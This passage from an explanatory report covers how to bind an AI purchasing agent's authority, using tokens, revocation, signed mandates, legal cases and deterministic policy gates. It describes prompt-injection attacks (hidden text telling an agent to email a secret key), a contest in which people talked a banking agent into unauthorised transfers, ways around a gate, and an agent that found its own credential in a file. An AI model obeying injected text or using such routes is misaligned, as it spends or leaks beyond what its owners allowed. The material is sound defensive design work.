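A thief who has only the token cannot produce the signature. NIST expects DPoP to help against many kinds of token theft. An attacker who controls the application's computer can still use the private key there, although special hardware can make the key hard to copy. DPoP also doesn't help against prompt injection, because the genuine application sends the unwanted order with a valid signature. The signed statement doesn't include the content of the order, so it isn't evidence that somebody wanted 400 boards.

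Mutual TLS offers similar protection by having both programs prove their identities when they open a connection. Kasselman and colleagues caution that many companies route traffic through intermediate systems that end one connection and open another, so the proof may not reach the final service.

### When one AI agent passes authority to another

The mandate allows another AI agent to collect prices for one workshop request, for up to 24 hours. The purchasing agent should not hand over its own token for this, since that token also allows orders. Instead, the application exchanges it for a new one, which contains these fields:

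```json
{
  "sub": "anna.keller",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://furniture.example/price-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://furniture.example/purchasing-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "prices:read"
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the agent that is acting now, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the agent that passed on the authority. Under McGuinness's draft, a service decides whether to grant access based on `sub` and the outermost `act`. Investigators can use the nested `act` to trace the chain of delegation.

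At each token exchange, the login service must ensure that the sub-agent receives no more authority than its parent has, because a model that has read a malicious quotation might request too much authority. CoSAI recommends narrowing the scope at every step and limiting the length of the delegation chain. The furniture maker needs only one step, so the price agent's token should not be exchangeable for another.

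Narrowing each token's permissions doesn't limit what the agents can spend in total. If the mandate let the purchasing agent pass on its right to order, the agent could give each of three sub-agents its full weekly limit of €12,000. None would have more authority than its parent, but together they could spend €36,000 a week. To keep the total within €12,000, either the system has to count all their spending against one limit, or the parent has to divide the €12,000 among them.

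CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026 the MCP Security Question Everyone Kept Asking* recommends exchanging tokens at every trust boundary, meaning wherever a request enters a system that other people control. It attributes a May 2025 incident at Asana, which makes work-management software, to a failure to do this. Data crossed between customers, affecting up to 1,000 companies. The direct cause was a flaw in how Asana separated its customers, so the case only loosely supports this rule.

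Revoking access is harder when one agent's token has been exchanged for another's, because RFC 8693 doesn't link the new token to the old one. If Keller revokes the purchasing agent's token, the price agent's token may keep working. To prevent this, the login service must record which token came from which and cancel them together. CoSAI suggests using a central revocation service or sending every system a message to stop accepting the affected tokens. The furniture maker should also issue shorter tokens and treat "up to 24 hours" as the limit on renewing them. With a single 24-hour token, the price agent could keep contacting suppliers until the next morning.

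### Revoking a one-hour token after ten minutes

The purchasing agent receives the sample token at 9:00. At 9:10 Keller sees a strange order and revokes the mandate. The login service stops issuing tokens, but the purchasing service checks only the token's signature, limits and expiry time, so the agent can keep buying for another 50 minutes, until the token expires.

If the agent placed a €2,000 order every five minutes from 9:15 to 9:55, it would place nine orders worth €18,000 in total. A weekly limit would stop it at €12,000, but the token can't store a running total because its content is fixed once the login service signs it.

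| Arrangement | When the AI agent's access ends |
| --- | --- |
| One-hour token, no further check | 10:00 |
| One-hour token, refresh token still active | Only when someone revokes the refresh token or it expires |
| Five-minute tokens that the login service stops renewing | 9:15 at the latest |
| Purchasing service asks the login service before every order | 9:10 |

Kasselman and colleagues treat short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. CoSAI recommends both: delegation tokens that last seconds to minutes, and a service that can cancel them almost at once. If the login service must confirm before every order that the token is still valid, no orders go out while that service is down. A furniture maker with a few orders a day can accept those delays in exchange for being able to stop a purchase immediately. For price enquiries, tokens that expire after five minutes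 are enough without this check.

Keller should test revocation before she needs it, by withdrawing a test agent's authority and timing how long its requests still succeed.

### Which parts are finished standards

The furniture maker can build all the basic parts of this setup from published standards, though not every login service supports them. Most documents written specifically for AI agents are drafts. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it. The IETF says people should cite drafts only as work in progress.

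One draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), proposed adding the AI agent's name to the consent request, so that Keller would approve a particular agent and not just an application. The draft was last revised in August 2025 and expired in February 2026. That doesn't necessarily make the idea bad, but a company that built its system on this draft has no active specification to follow.

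| Document | Status at the start of December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| OAuth 2.0, token exchange, detailed authorisation requests, DPoP | Published IETF standards |
| Kasselman and colleagues, on applying existing standards to AI agents | Individual draft, expires 7 January 2027 |
| Liu and colleagues, on policies and consent | Individual draft, expires 7 January 2027 |
| McGuinness, on naming the actor consistently | Individual draft; its first version had an expiry date of 1 November 2026 |
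| Thilina and Dissanayaka, on consent to a named agent | Expired draft |
| Booth and colleagues, NIST's concept paper | Draft from February 2026 |
| CoSAI's paper on agent identity | Version 1.0, approved in March 2026; industry guidance, not a standard |

NIST's work is also at an early stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues was open for comments until 2 April and covered only AI agents that companies use within systems they control. It excluded agents from untrusted outside sources, so it offers little help to a timber supplier that receives an order from an unknown agent. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk in November.

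Since then, the institute has published a summary of the comments and two blog posts, the second titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Galluzzo's announcement mentions a planned project to demonstrate agent identity in practice. The NIST centre responsible, NCCoE, still calls the project "potential" on its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"). In September, NIST (2026) announced that it had finished its more general guidance on protecting access tokens.

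### Do AI agents need a new identity system?

CoSAI (2026), in a summary of its paper, calls agent identity "an extension problem, not a rip-and-replace problem". Companies already have login services, ways to revoke access and staff who understand them. With a separate system for AI agents, companies would have to duplicate all of these and keep the two systems consistent. Kasselman and colleagues also see no need for new protocols. They treat an AI agent as a workload (a running program that needs an identity) and argue that new designs developed in isolation often duplicate existing ones and may not work together.

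In *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a paper from the software company WSO2, Kalyanasundaram argues that identities for people, shared accounts and workloads were not designed for software that plans and delegates by itself. The paper proposes making AI agents a separate kind of identity, each with an accountable owner. CoSAI also wants each agent to have a distinct identity but would add it to existing systems, so the two positions are closer than their wording suggests.

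A reader from the company Hushmesh made a more fundamental objection in a comment on NIST's August post. When AI agents from several companies work together, each company has to trust the others' administrators, keys and servers, and an access token doesn't let it check them. Hushmesh wants a new architecture that makes these checks possible. It has spent years developing one, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but access tokens do have this limitation. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, also told NIST that people and AI agents expect more detailed control than existing identity systems provide.

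The existing standards are the better choice for purchases that stay within the furniture maker's own systems. The company controls the login service, the AI agent and the purchasing service, so it doesn't have to rely on an outsider's keys or administrators. Hushmesh's argument is stronger when the order reaches a supplier, who has no particular reason to trust the furniture maker's login service.

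As another commenter wrote, permissions control an AI agent's reach but not what it does within that reach. A new identity system would have the same limitation. If the workshop wants 10 boards and the AI agent orders 100 for €1,200, the agent has still used its own identity, a valid token and a permitted supplier, and the amount is below €2,000.

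## Prove the AI agent's authority to another company

The purchasing agent's token names both Anna Keller and the agent, but only the furniture maker's own systems receive it. The timber supplier sees only a login with a stored password, so it cannot tell whether an AI agent placed the order, who approved it or what limits applied.

Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, describes a dispute over an agent's authority in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026). A shopper tells an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. When the shopper challenges the charge, the retailer has a record of an order from her account, the AI provider has a record of her instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records can be accurate,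 but none connects the charge to the instruction.

The purchase goes through because the application still holds a valid OAuth access token that permits checkout, and the retailer checks only the token. The shopper may have given the application access to her account weeks earlier. The instruction "do not buy it" stays in the AI provider's systems, so the retailer never receives it.

### Five things the proof needs

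Luitel lists five things that would let the companies settle such a dispute:

- A link between the user's account, the agent and the task. The AI provider signs a record of which account gave this task to which agent, and when. The provider's name alone is not enough, since it doesn't identify the particular agent.
- Limits for this task. For the shirt, they could be to search for 15 minutes, buy nothing and pass no purchasing power to another agent. The provider keeps the user's original words, and the user approves the structured version before the agent starts.
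- A reference that every company involved stores with its own records. It lets investigators match the records but gives the agent no authority. It should be random and short-lived, because companies could otherwise use it to track the user.
- A check before each action. The retailer compares the purchase with the signed limits at checkout and refuses it if buying is forbidden.
- Records that nobody can alter without others being able to detect it.

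For the 40 boards, the furniture maker's login service could sign a record like this one, which the purchasing service then sends to the supplier with the order:

```json
{
  "principal": "furniture.example",
  "approved_by": "anna.keller",
  "agent": "spiffe://furniture.example/purchasing-agent",
  "task_ref": "9f3c-71ab",
  "supplier_id": "S-014",
  "action": "buy",
  "item": "board",
  "max_quantity": 40,
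  "max_total_eur": 480,
  "expires": "2026-12-07T16:00:00Z"
}
```

If the agent then orders 400 boards, the supplier's program can reject the order before anyone cuts timber. If the supplier accepts it anyway, the record is evidence that the supplier knew the limit.

The supplier also needs to know that the signature comes from the furniture maker. Two companies that trade regularly can exchange their public keys when they sign a framework contract. A seller that has never dealt with the furniture maker needs somebody both sides trust to vouch for the key. Payment companies are an obvious candidate because they already connect buyers and sellers who don't know each other.

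### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, provides several of the things on Luitel's list. Version 0.2 of the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, involves these parties besides the user:

- The shopping agent finds the goods and fills the cart.
- The merchant sells them.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment.
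- The merchant's payment processor handles the payment.
- The trusted surface is a screen on which the user sees and approves what she is signing. It must run on ordinary code with no language model involved.

The designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker. Every party must therefore run its checks in deterministic code, even if it uses a model for other work.

AP2 calls its signed records "mandates". Each concerns one purchase, so it is much narrower than the furniture maker's mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. Both come in an open form, which sets limits for a purchase the agent has not chosen yet, and a closed form, which covers one exact purchase.

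If the user is present, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a description of the checkout.
2. The trusted surface shows the user the checkout and the payment, and she signs a closed mandate for each. Both mandates contain a fingerprint of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can change the price afterwards without breaking the match.
3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and releases a payment credential.
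4. The agent gives that credential and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the checkout it signed, and the payment processor checks that the credential is valid for this checkout.
5. The merchant and the payment processor each return a receipt, even if they refuse.

If the user will be absent, she signs open mandates beforehand. They contain her limits, the agent's public key and an expiry time, which should be as early as the task allows. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs the closed mandates with its own key, without the user seeing the final cart, and presents both sets. The merchant and the payment companies check that the user authorised this key and that the purchase is within her limits.

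| Signed record | Who signs it | What it is evidence of | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkout | Merchant | What the merchant offered, and at what price | The merchant, against the checkout mandate |
| Open checkout mandate (user absent) | User | Limits on what this agent may buy | Merchant |
| Open payment mandate (user absent) | User | Limits on what this agent may pay | Payment companies |
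| Closed checkout mandate | User if present, agent if absent | Approval of this exact purchase | Merchant |
| Closed payment mandate | User if present, agent if absent | Approval to pay for this exact purchase | Payment companies |

Suppose Keller signs open mandates for at most 40 boards and €480, and overnight the agent fills a cart with 400 boards for €4,800. The agent can sign the closed mandates, but the supplier's program must refuse the order. If the open mandates had contained only the company's €5,000 limit, the order would have passed. The limits therefore have to come from the workshop's request. AP2 lets companies define new kinds of limit if the existing ones don't fit.

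In the shirt case, the shopper would not have signed a mandate to buy, so a retailer following AP2 would have had to refuse the sale. But the agent could still have bought the shirt with an ordinary login and a stored card if the retailer also accepted those.

AP2 is vulnerable when the same open mandate could pay for several purchases. The specification forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, but relies on the agent to enforce this rule on itself. An agent under an attacker's control could present the same mandates to three suppliers at once, and each supplier would see an order within Keller's limits. The credential provider is the most likely to notice because it receives all three payment requests, but only if it keeps count of them.

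The specification also leaves others to decide how the agent turns a request into a mandate, how one agent passes a mandate to another, and how long companies must keep the evidence. In a dispute, the merchant may hold the checkout mandate while the credential provider holds the payment mandate, and AP2 has no automatic way to bring them together. Luitel adds that AP2 does not specify who bears the loss.

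### Visa's scheme

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Agents using it attach a cryptographic signature to their requests, so a merchant can tell a known shopping agent from an impostor or an unwanted bot. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, Visa's protocol focuses on whether the agent is genuine, while AP2 is meant to carry what the user authorised.

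Visa's check would not have prevented the purchase of the shirt, because the agent at the checkout was genuine. It would help a retailer admit some agents and block others, which a checkout mandate alone does not do. The two schemes check different things, so a merchant could reasonably want both.

Mastercard and Google have developed a scheme called Verifiable Intent. Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agent Payments Protocol* reports that the companies contributed it and AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys, in May 2026. FIDO working groups will continue to standardise them, so the details may change. Each AP2 mandate carries a version number, so a merchant can at least recognise a format it doesn't support.

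### What a valid signature cannot show

A valid signature is good evidence that the holder of a particular key signed particular content, but not that the user understood it. The shopping agent drafts the mandate and may misread the request, and the user may approve the draft without noticing the mistake. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands found that people often do this with approval prompts. Luitel therefore wants the provider to keep the user's original words. If the workshop's message asked for 40 boards and the signed limit is 400, an investigator can then see where the error arose.

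The signature may be the AI provider's instead of the user's. AP2 lets merchants and payment companies rely on a list of trusted AI providers, and AP2's *Flow Examples* notes that the provider's key then replaces the user's. In that case, the mandate contains the provider's assurance that the user agreed. A shopper who disputes a purchase may not accept that assurance from the company whose agent made the purchase.

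Keller's signature also doesn't prove that the furniture maker authorized her to buy. The supplier has to establish that as it would for any purchasing manager, for instance from the framework contract. The signature stays valid even if Keller changes her mind, so the supplier would have to check with the furniture maker at the time of the order, as with an access token.

### Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission counts?

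Proving that a user authorised an AI agent doesn't establish that a website has to admit it. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart.

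In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store. It reasoned that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's (Yona, 2026, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban because it found that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law.

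The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" to mean a person, which in law includes a company, and called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). If the assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon, then either Perplexity or the customer had to be.

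The court decided this by looking at whose computer contacted Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. But the customer's browser sends every request to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. The court concluded that the customer accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

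An earlier Ninth Circuit ruling supported Amazon's position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the court had held a company liable under the CFAA for causing messages to be sent through Facebook. The judges in the Amazon case noted that the earlier decision mostly concerned authorisation and assumed that access had occurred. They found Comet closer to the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. They also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's interpretation could have made customers criminally liable for using an AI browser.

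The result of this test depends heavily on how the product is built. If Perplexity ran the same browser in its own data centre, the customer would notice little difference, but the court might rule differently. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at what providers do for their users, and to hold providers responsible once they cross an "undefined and currently invisible line".

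The court limited its ruling to access under the CFAA on the facts before it. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other contexts, including tort claims, and did not decide whose contract a purchase would be. In a footnote, it preserved Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray recall that hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn, won its CFAA argument on appeal, but a court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

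On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

A user's permission for an agent to act for her is separate from a platform's permission for the agent to use its site. The retailer allowed the shirt purchase, but the shopper had not authorized it. Comet's users let it use Amazon's site without Amazon's permission. The furniture maker needs both permissions, so its framework contract with the timber supplier should expressly allow orders by an AI agent and state how the agent will identify itself. If a supplier has no such contract, someone has to read its website's terms before the agent logs in.

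### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would require the largest platforms to give their users' AI agents access. It defines a "custodial user agent" as one with authority to act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says covered platforms would have to let these agents act "on the same terms as a user", through interfaces open to competing agents. The June discussion draft, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), applied this requirement to services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month.

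As introduced, the bill would require agents to protect users' data, follow their instructions and reasonable expectations, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, and keep real-time records. Agents would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and could not use users' data for advertising. No contract could waive these duties. Buying the shirt would have broken the duty to follow instructions. The draft would also let an agent pass authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the second agent would have the same duties.

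The draft would require providers to register with the FTC before their agents could use the platforms' interfaces. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules, and penalties could be calculated separately for each affected user. The FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, so registration would not necessarily prove that anyone had tested the agent. A platform could refuse an agent whose provider had not registered or whose user had withdrawn consent.

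The bill asks NIST to identify open protocols for agents, or to develop standards where none exist. These protocols and standards would cover credentials that prove a limited, revocable delegation of authority to an agent, checks of the agent's identity and registration, and auditable records of its actions. The draft added a way to communicate revocations in real time and gave NIST 180 days for the work. NIST would then have to address the outside agents that its concept paper left out.

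Critics have raised several objections:

- The bill does not expressly require companies to keep evidence that connects the user's instruction with the agent's action and the final charge. Luitel points out that each company could keep good records and still leave the shirt dispute unresolved.
- It does not settle when an agent's act binds the user, or who bears the loss if a registered agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine give the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive booking than the user expected.
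- Mandatory access could give attackers more ways into a platform, and registration does not stop prompt injection. The draft let platforms set security standards, but they would have to report each refusal under those standards to the FTC.
- It assumes that agents enter through a separate interface. Davis Wright Tremaine note that it does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser, which is how Comet works.

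The first two objections are the most serious for anyone who wants proof of authority, because the bill does more to get agents onto platforms than to resolve what happens afterwards. The draft provided for a group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes, but those proposals would not settle who has to pay for the shopper's shirt.

The official record, U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day he introduced it. It appears to have made no progress since. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it. Even if it became law, a timber supplier would be far too small to fall under the draft's threshold, and the furniture maker would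 still have to agree with the supplier on how its agent proves its authority.

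## Place the binding rules outside the model

A signed limit helps only if the supplier checks it, and many suppliers will not. The furniture maker therefore needs its own gate to check each tool call before it takes effect. The gate applies a policy, which is the mandate's rules written in a form a computer can check.

### Which rules need a gate

A rule belongs in the gate if the company can't accept what happens when the model ignores it. In the furniture maker's mandate, these are:

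- Spending limits: €5,000 per order and €12,000 per week.
- Permitted counterparties: only approved suppliers.
- Forbidden acts: payments, customs declarations and changes to the supplier list.
- Required approvals: for example, for orders above €2,000.
- Revocation: no more orders once Keller has withdrawn the mandate. A model in the middle of a task may not even receive the news.

Other rules, such as keeping a polite tone or preferring the faster of two approved suppliers, can stay in the model's instructions. If the model ignores them, a supplier gets a brusque email or the boards arrive a day later. Some important rules, such as "Buy boards that suit a table top", also have to stay there because no program can check them reliably. The spending limits reduce the money lost on unsuitable boards but don't prevent the model from buying them.

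The prompt should still mention the limits. It can't enforce them, but if the €5,000 limit is in the prompt, the model will propose fewer orders that the gate has to refuse.

Free text is hard for a gate to check. The mandate lets the AI agent ask for prices without approval but requires approval for a forecast, and the agent can send both through the same email tool. The furniture maker can replace that tool with a narrower one that accepts an item, a quantity and a delivery date and inserts them into an enquiry with fixed wording. Any other message then waits for Keller's approval.

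### The reference monitor

The idea behind such a gate comes from computer security in the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, concluded that the systems then on sale could not withstand a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run programs. The study proposed building secure systems around a "reference monitor", which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does this has to meet three requirements:

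- Nobody can tamper with it, including the programs it checks.
- It runs every time, without exceptions.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how Honeywell's GCOS III system failed all three. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor instead, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. Several teams had also broken into it.

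*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out similar principles. A system should check every access, keep the mechanism simple, and base its decisions on permission rather than exclusion. The mandate follows the last principle by forbidding "everything else" instead of trying to list every bad action.

In an AI agent, the model takes the place of the untrusted program. It has legitimate access, but a hostile quotation may influence its output. The software that runs the agent is often large and changes frequently, so it makes a poor reference monitor. The furniture maker's purchasing service is a better place for the gate because it is small and already holds the suppliers' passwords.

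### How the gate handles an order

In the wrong-quantity case, the order goes through these steps:

1. The model produces a tool call for 400 boards at €12 each from supplier S-014.
2. The application sends the call to the purchasing service with the AI agent's access token.
3. The gate checks the form of the call and asks the login service whether the token is still valid. This is how revocation takes effect.
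4. The gate looks up the supplier in the company's approved list and the price in the supplier's current price list. It calculates a total of €4,800.
5. The total is above €2,000, so the gate holds the order and asks Keller.
6. If she approves, the purchasing service retrieves the supplier's password and places the order. If she refuses, it sends the refusal back to the model.

The model proposes an action, and the gate determines whether it goes ahead. Only the gate's side has the credentials needed to place the order, so the model cannot do so directly, whatever it writes in a tool call.

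The gate must look up the price in step 4 because the model writes the price in the tool call. If the gate used that price and the model had written €4 instead of €12, the order would appear to cost €1,600 and would go out without approval. The gate should take every fact it relies on from a source the model cannot change.

### The command gate and its theorem

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe this kind of gate formally. Their "command gate" has four parts:

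- 𝒜 is a finite set of action types, such as "request a price" and "place an order".
- 𝒯 defines the parameters that actions can take, such as a whole number for the quantity.
- 𝒫 is the set of policy rules.
- σ is a function that returns "allow" or "deny" for a given action, its parameters and its context, such as who is asking and in which session.

The model can only propose an action from 𝒜. A program without a language model evaluates σ, and if the result is "allow", another trusted program turns the proposal into a real tool call.

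Under their theorem, no sequence of model outputs can make a correctly implemented gate execute an action that is not in 𝒜, or one for which σ(action, parameters, context) = deny. "Correctly implemented" means that σ always gives the same answer for the same input, every action passes through the gate, and no language model takes part in the decision.

The theorem follows almost directly from these assumptions, since a program that executes only what σ allows cannot execute what σ denies. The hard part is making the assumptions true, and the context needs particular care. If the model could fill in a context field such as "approved by Keller", hidden text in a quotation could cause it to record a false approval without violating the theorem.

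The guarantee is still valuable because it does not depend on how persuasive an attacker is. Bhattarai and Vu contrast it with training a model to resist prompt injection. They argue that if a model separates commands from data only by reading them, an attacker who controls some of the text always has a chance of getting data treated as a command. Their proof is a sketch and doesn't establish how large that chance is or that attacks on a particular model are likely.

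The theorem guarantees nothing about actions that σ allows. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a user who has permission to send emails and sends a harmful one. Likewise, the gate lets through an order for 100 boards instead of 10 unless the policy has a rule about quantities. The theorem also doesn't show that the policy is correct. If someone enters the limit as €50,000 instead of €5,000, the gate will enforce the wrong limit.

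#### Limiting what outside text can influence

Bhattarai and Vu add labels that record where information came from and how sensitive it is, and the gate uses them in its decisions. In one example, a PDF contains hidden text telling an AI agent to email a secret key to an attacker. Even if the model proposes the email, the gate blocks it because the key is labeled "confidential".

The other mechanism separates reading from acting. One component reads outside documents and can only propose actions. Another carries out the actions the gate allows and receives extracted fields or summaries instead of the original documents. For the furniture maker, those fields could be the price, quantity and delivery date from a quotation. A false price could still get through, but a hidden paragraph about a three-year contract would not, because there would be no field for it.

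David C recommends a simpler rule from an online discussion between two developers. A model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. The rule would suit an agent that answers emails from strangers. If applied strictly to the purchasing agent, it would block every order based on a supplier's quotation, so extracting fixed fields is more practical there.

Bhattarai and Vu set targets for their design but report no test results. They want no forbidden actions in attack tests, wrongful refusals below 5%, a fall in task success of less than 10%, and a median decision time below 50 milliseconds.

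### An authorisation function with five properties

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, presents a similar design together with a working implementation, the Open Agent Passport. The central function is:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call. P is the agent's "passport", a signed statement of its identity, permitted actions and limits. Π is the policy. D is the decision, which can be "allow", "deny" or "escalate" to a person, and L is a signed log entry. Uchibeke requires five properties:

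- Determinism: the same inputs always produce the same decision.
- Completeness: every valid input produces a decision.
- Failing closed: if the passport is invalid or the policy is unavailable, the decision is "deny".
- Non-bypassability: the tool call cannot run unless the decision is "allow".
- Auditability: every decision produces a signed log entry.

The implementation runs its checks in a fixed order. It refuses the call if the passport is not active, if the passport does not list the action, if no policy exists for the action, or if the agent's owner has not been verified thoroughly enough. It then tests the call against each rule in the policy and refuses it if it breaks one. Each refusal includes a reason, such as "limit exceeded", which the AI agent can pass on to the user.

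The function alone cannot prove that an agent is unable to bypass it. That depends on the software around the model calling the function before every action, which Uchibeke states as an assumption. The implementation also lacked the "escalate" decision when the paper appeared in March, so a company using that version would have had to build its own step to hold an order for Keller.

#### The banking experiment

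Uchibeke's company, APort, ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The agent used the same model and gate at all five difficulty levels, but the policy became stricter at higher levels. The paper compares the easiest level with the hardest, which carried a $5,000 prize.

| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
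| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the gate | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

Under the permissive policy, the model refused to propose a transfer in 202 attempts, about a quarter of the total. The gate received the other 586 and allowed 581 of them. The remaining seven successes occurred before APort had fully connected the gate.

The 74.6% is good evidence that the model was a weak defence on its own. The zero is more limited evidence for the gate. Uchibeke describes the restrictive policy as having no permitted actions and a limit of $0, so a working gate had to refuse every transfer. The result shows that no participant found a way around the gate, but not how well it separates good transfers from bad ones. The experiment also did not measure how many legitimate transfers would be blocked by a policy that a bank could use.

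Participants chose their own level, so the two groups may have differed. Most participants relied on persuasion instead of technical attacks. Uchibeke founded APort and has an interest in the outcome. Anderson had already warned against reading too much into such contests. If hired attackers fail to break into a system, its security is still unknown.

A gate adds too little delay to matter for a purchasing agent. In 1,000 requests to APort's online service, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding network time. A version on the user's own computer took 174 milliseconds, mostly because it had to start a new program each time.

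### Tie the approval to the order that goes out

Suppose Keller approves an order for 200 boards at €12 each, or €2,400 in total. The model could then produce a new call for 400 boards, or a program could send the approved order twice after a network error. A token limited to this supplier, quantity and price would block the order for 400 but not the duplicate, because the token stays valid until it expires.

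Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify how to connect a decision to one exact action. Applied to Keller's order, their method works like this:

1. The application completes the proposed order, so that nobody can choose a quantity or supplier later.
2. The gate writes the order in a standard form and calculates its fingerprint, a short value that in practice changes whenever the content does.
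3. It checks the order against the policy and the required evidence, including Keller's approval. It records the decision with the fingerprint, the policy version and an expiry time. This record does not yet permit anything.
4. If the decision is positive, the gate issues a single-use grant for this order.
5. Immediately before the order goes out, the gate calculates the fingerprint again and checks that the policy, the evidence and the relevant circumstances have not changed. In one indivisible step, it marks the grant as consumed and executes the order.

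A grant can also expire or be revoked, and it cannot return to "issued" from any of these states. If someone changes the policy after Keller's approval, the gate has to decide again.

The paper's worked example is a transfer of 7,500 USDC, a digital currency, to an approved recipient called Alice. If the recipient changes to Bob after the decision, the fingerprint no longer matches and the transfer fails. Wu and colleagues also ran 100 trials in which they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one request succeeded in each trial. In another 100 trials, one program tried to use a grant while another tried to revoke it, and no transfer took place after a revocation.

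The authors work for a security company. They ran these tests on a small program that kept the grants in memory and moved no real money. The tests show that a program can follow the specification, but not that a payment system built on it would be secure.

The indivisible step is harder when the order goes to a supplier's computer, because the connection might fail after the supplier accepts the order but before the purchasing service receives the confirmation. The safest approach is to mark the grant as used before sending the order, give the order a unique number, and, if no confirmation arrives, ask the supplier whether it accepted the order instead of sending it again. In rare cases an order will not go out and someone will have to restart it, which costs less than buying 200 unwanted boards.

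The method also cannot correct an error made before the approval. If Keller approves 400 boards without noticing the extra zero, the system will ensure that 400 are ordered.

### Four design errors that defeat a gate

#### A second route to the supplier

A gate controls only the actions that pass through it. Wu and colleagues list ways around it, including an administrator's interface, another tool and a separately held credential. If the furniture maker's AI agent also has a web browser, it may be able to order through the supplier's website. With an unrestricted email tool, it could write "please send 400 boards" to the supplier, which can be a binding offer.

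The second route may be a setting that looks harmless. Developers who build on Anthropic's agent software can supply their own function to check tool calls. Anthropic warns that if they also put a tool on the list of allowed tools, the software generally approves calls to that tool before it consults the function. A developer could write a correct check for orders and then disable it by adding the ordering tool to this list.

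To find such routes, the company should list the accounts, email addresses and people from which the supplier accepts orders. The supplier can then agree to accept automated orders only from the purchasing service's account.

#### Credentials within the model's reach

An AI agent can still get a password that was left out of its prompt if it can open the file that contains it. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has no file restrictions when first installed, so an approved command can reach authentication keys on the user's computer. A sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, can help, but the university says the most common mistake is assuming that the built-in sandbox restricts everything.

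The agent at PocketOS found its token this way. The purchasing service should therefore run under a separate account, preferably on a separate machine, and the AI agent should not have permission to read the service's files.

#### A gate that allows actions when it fails

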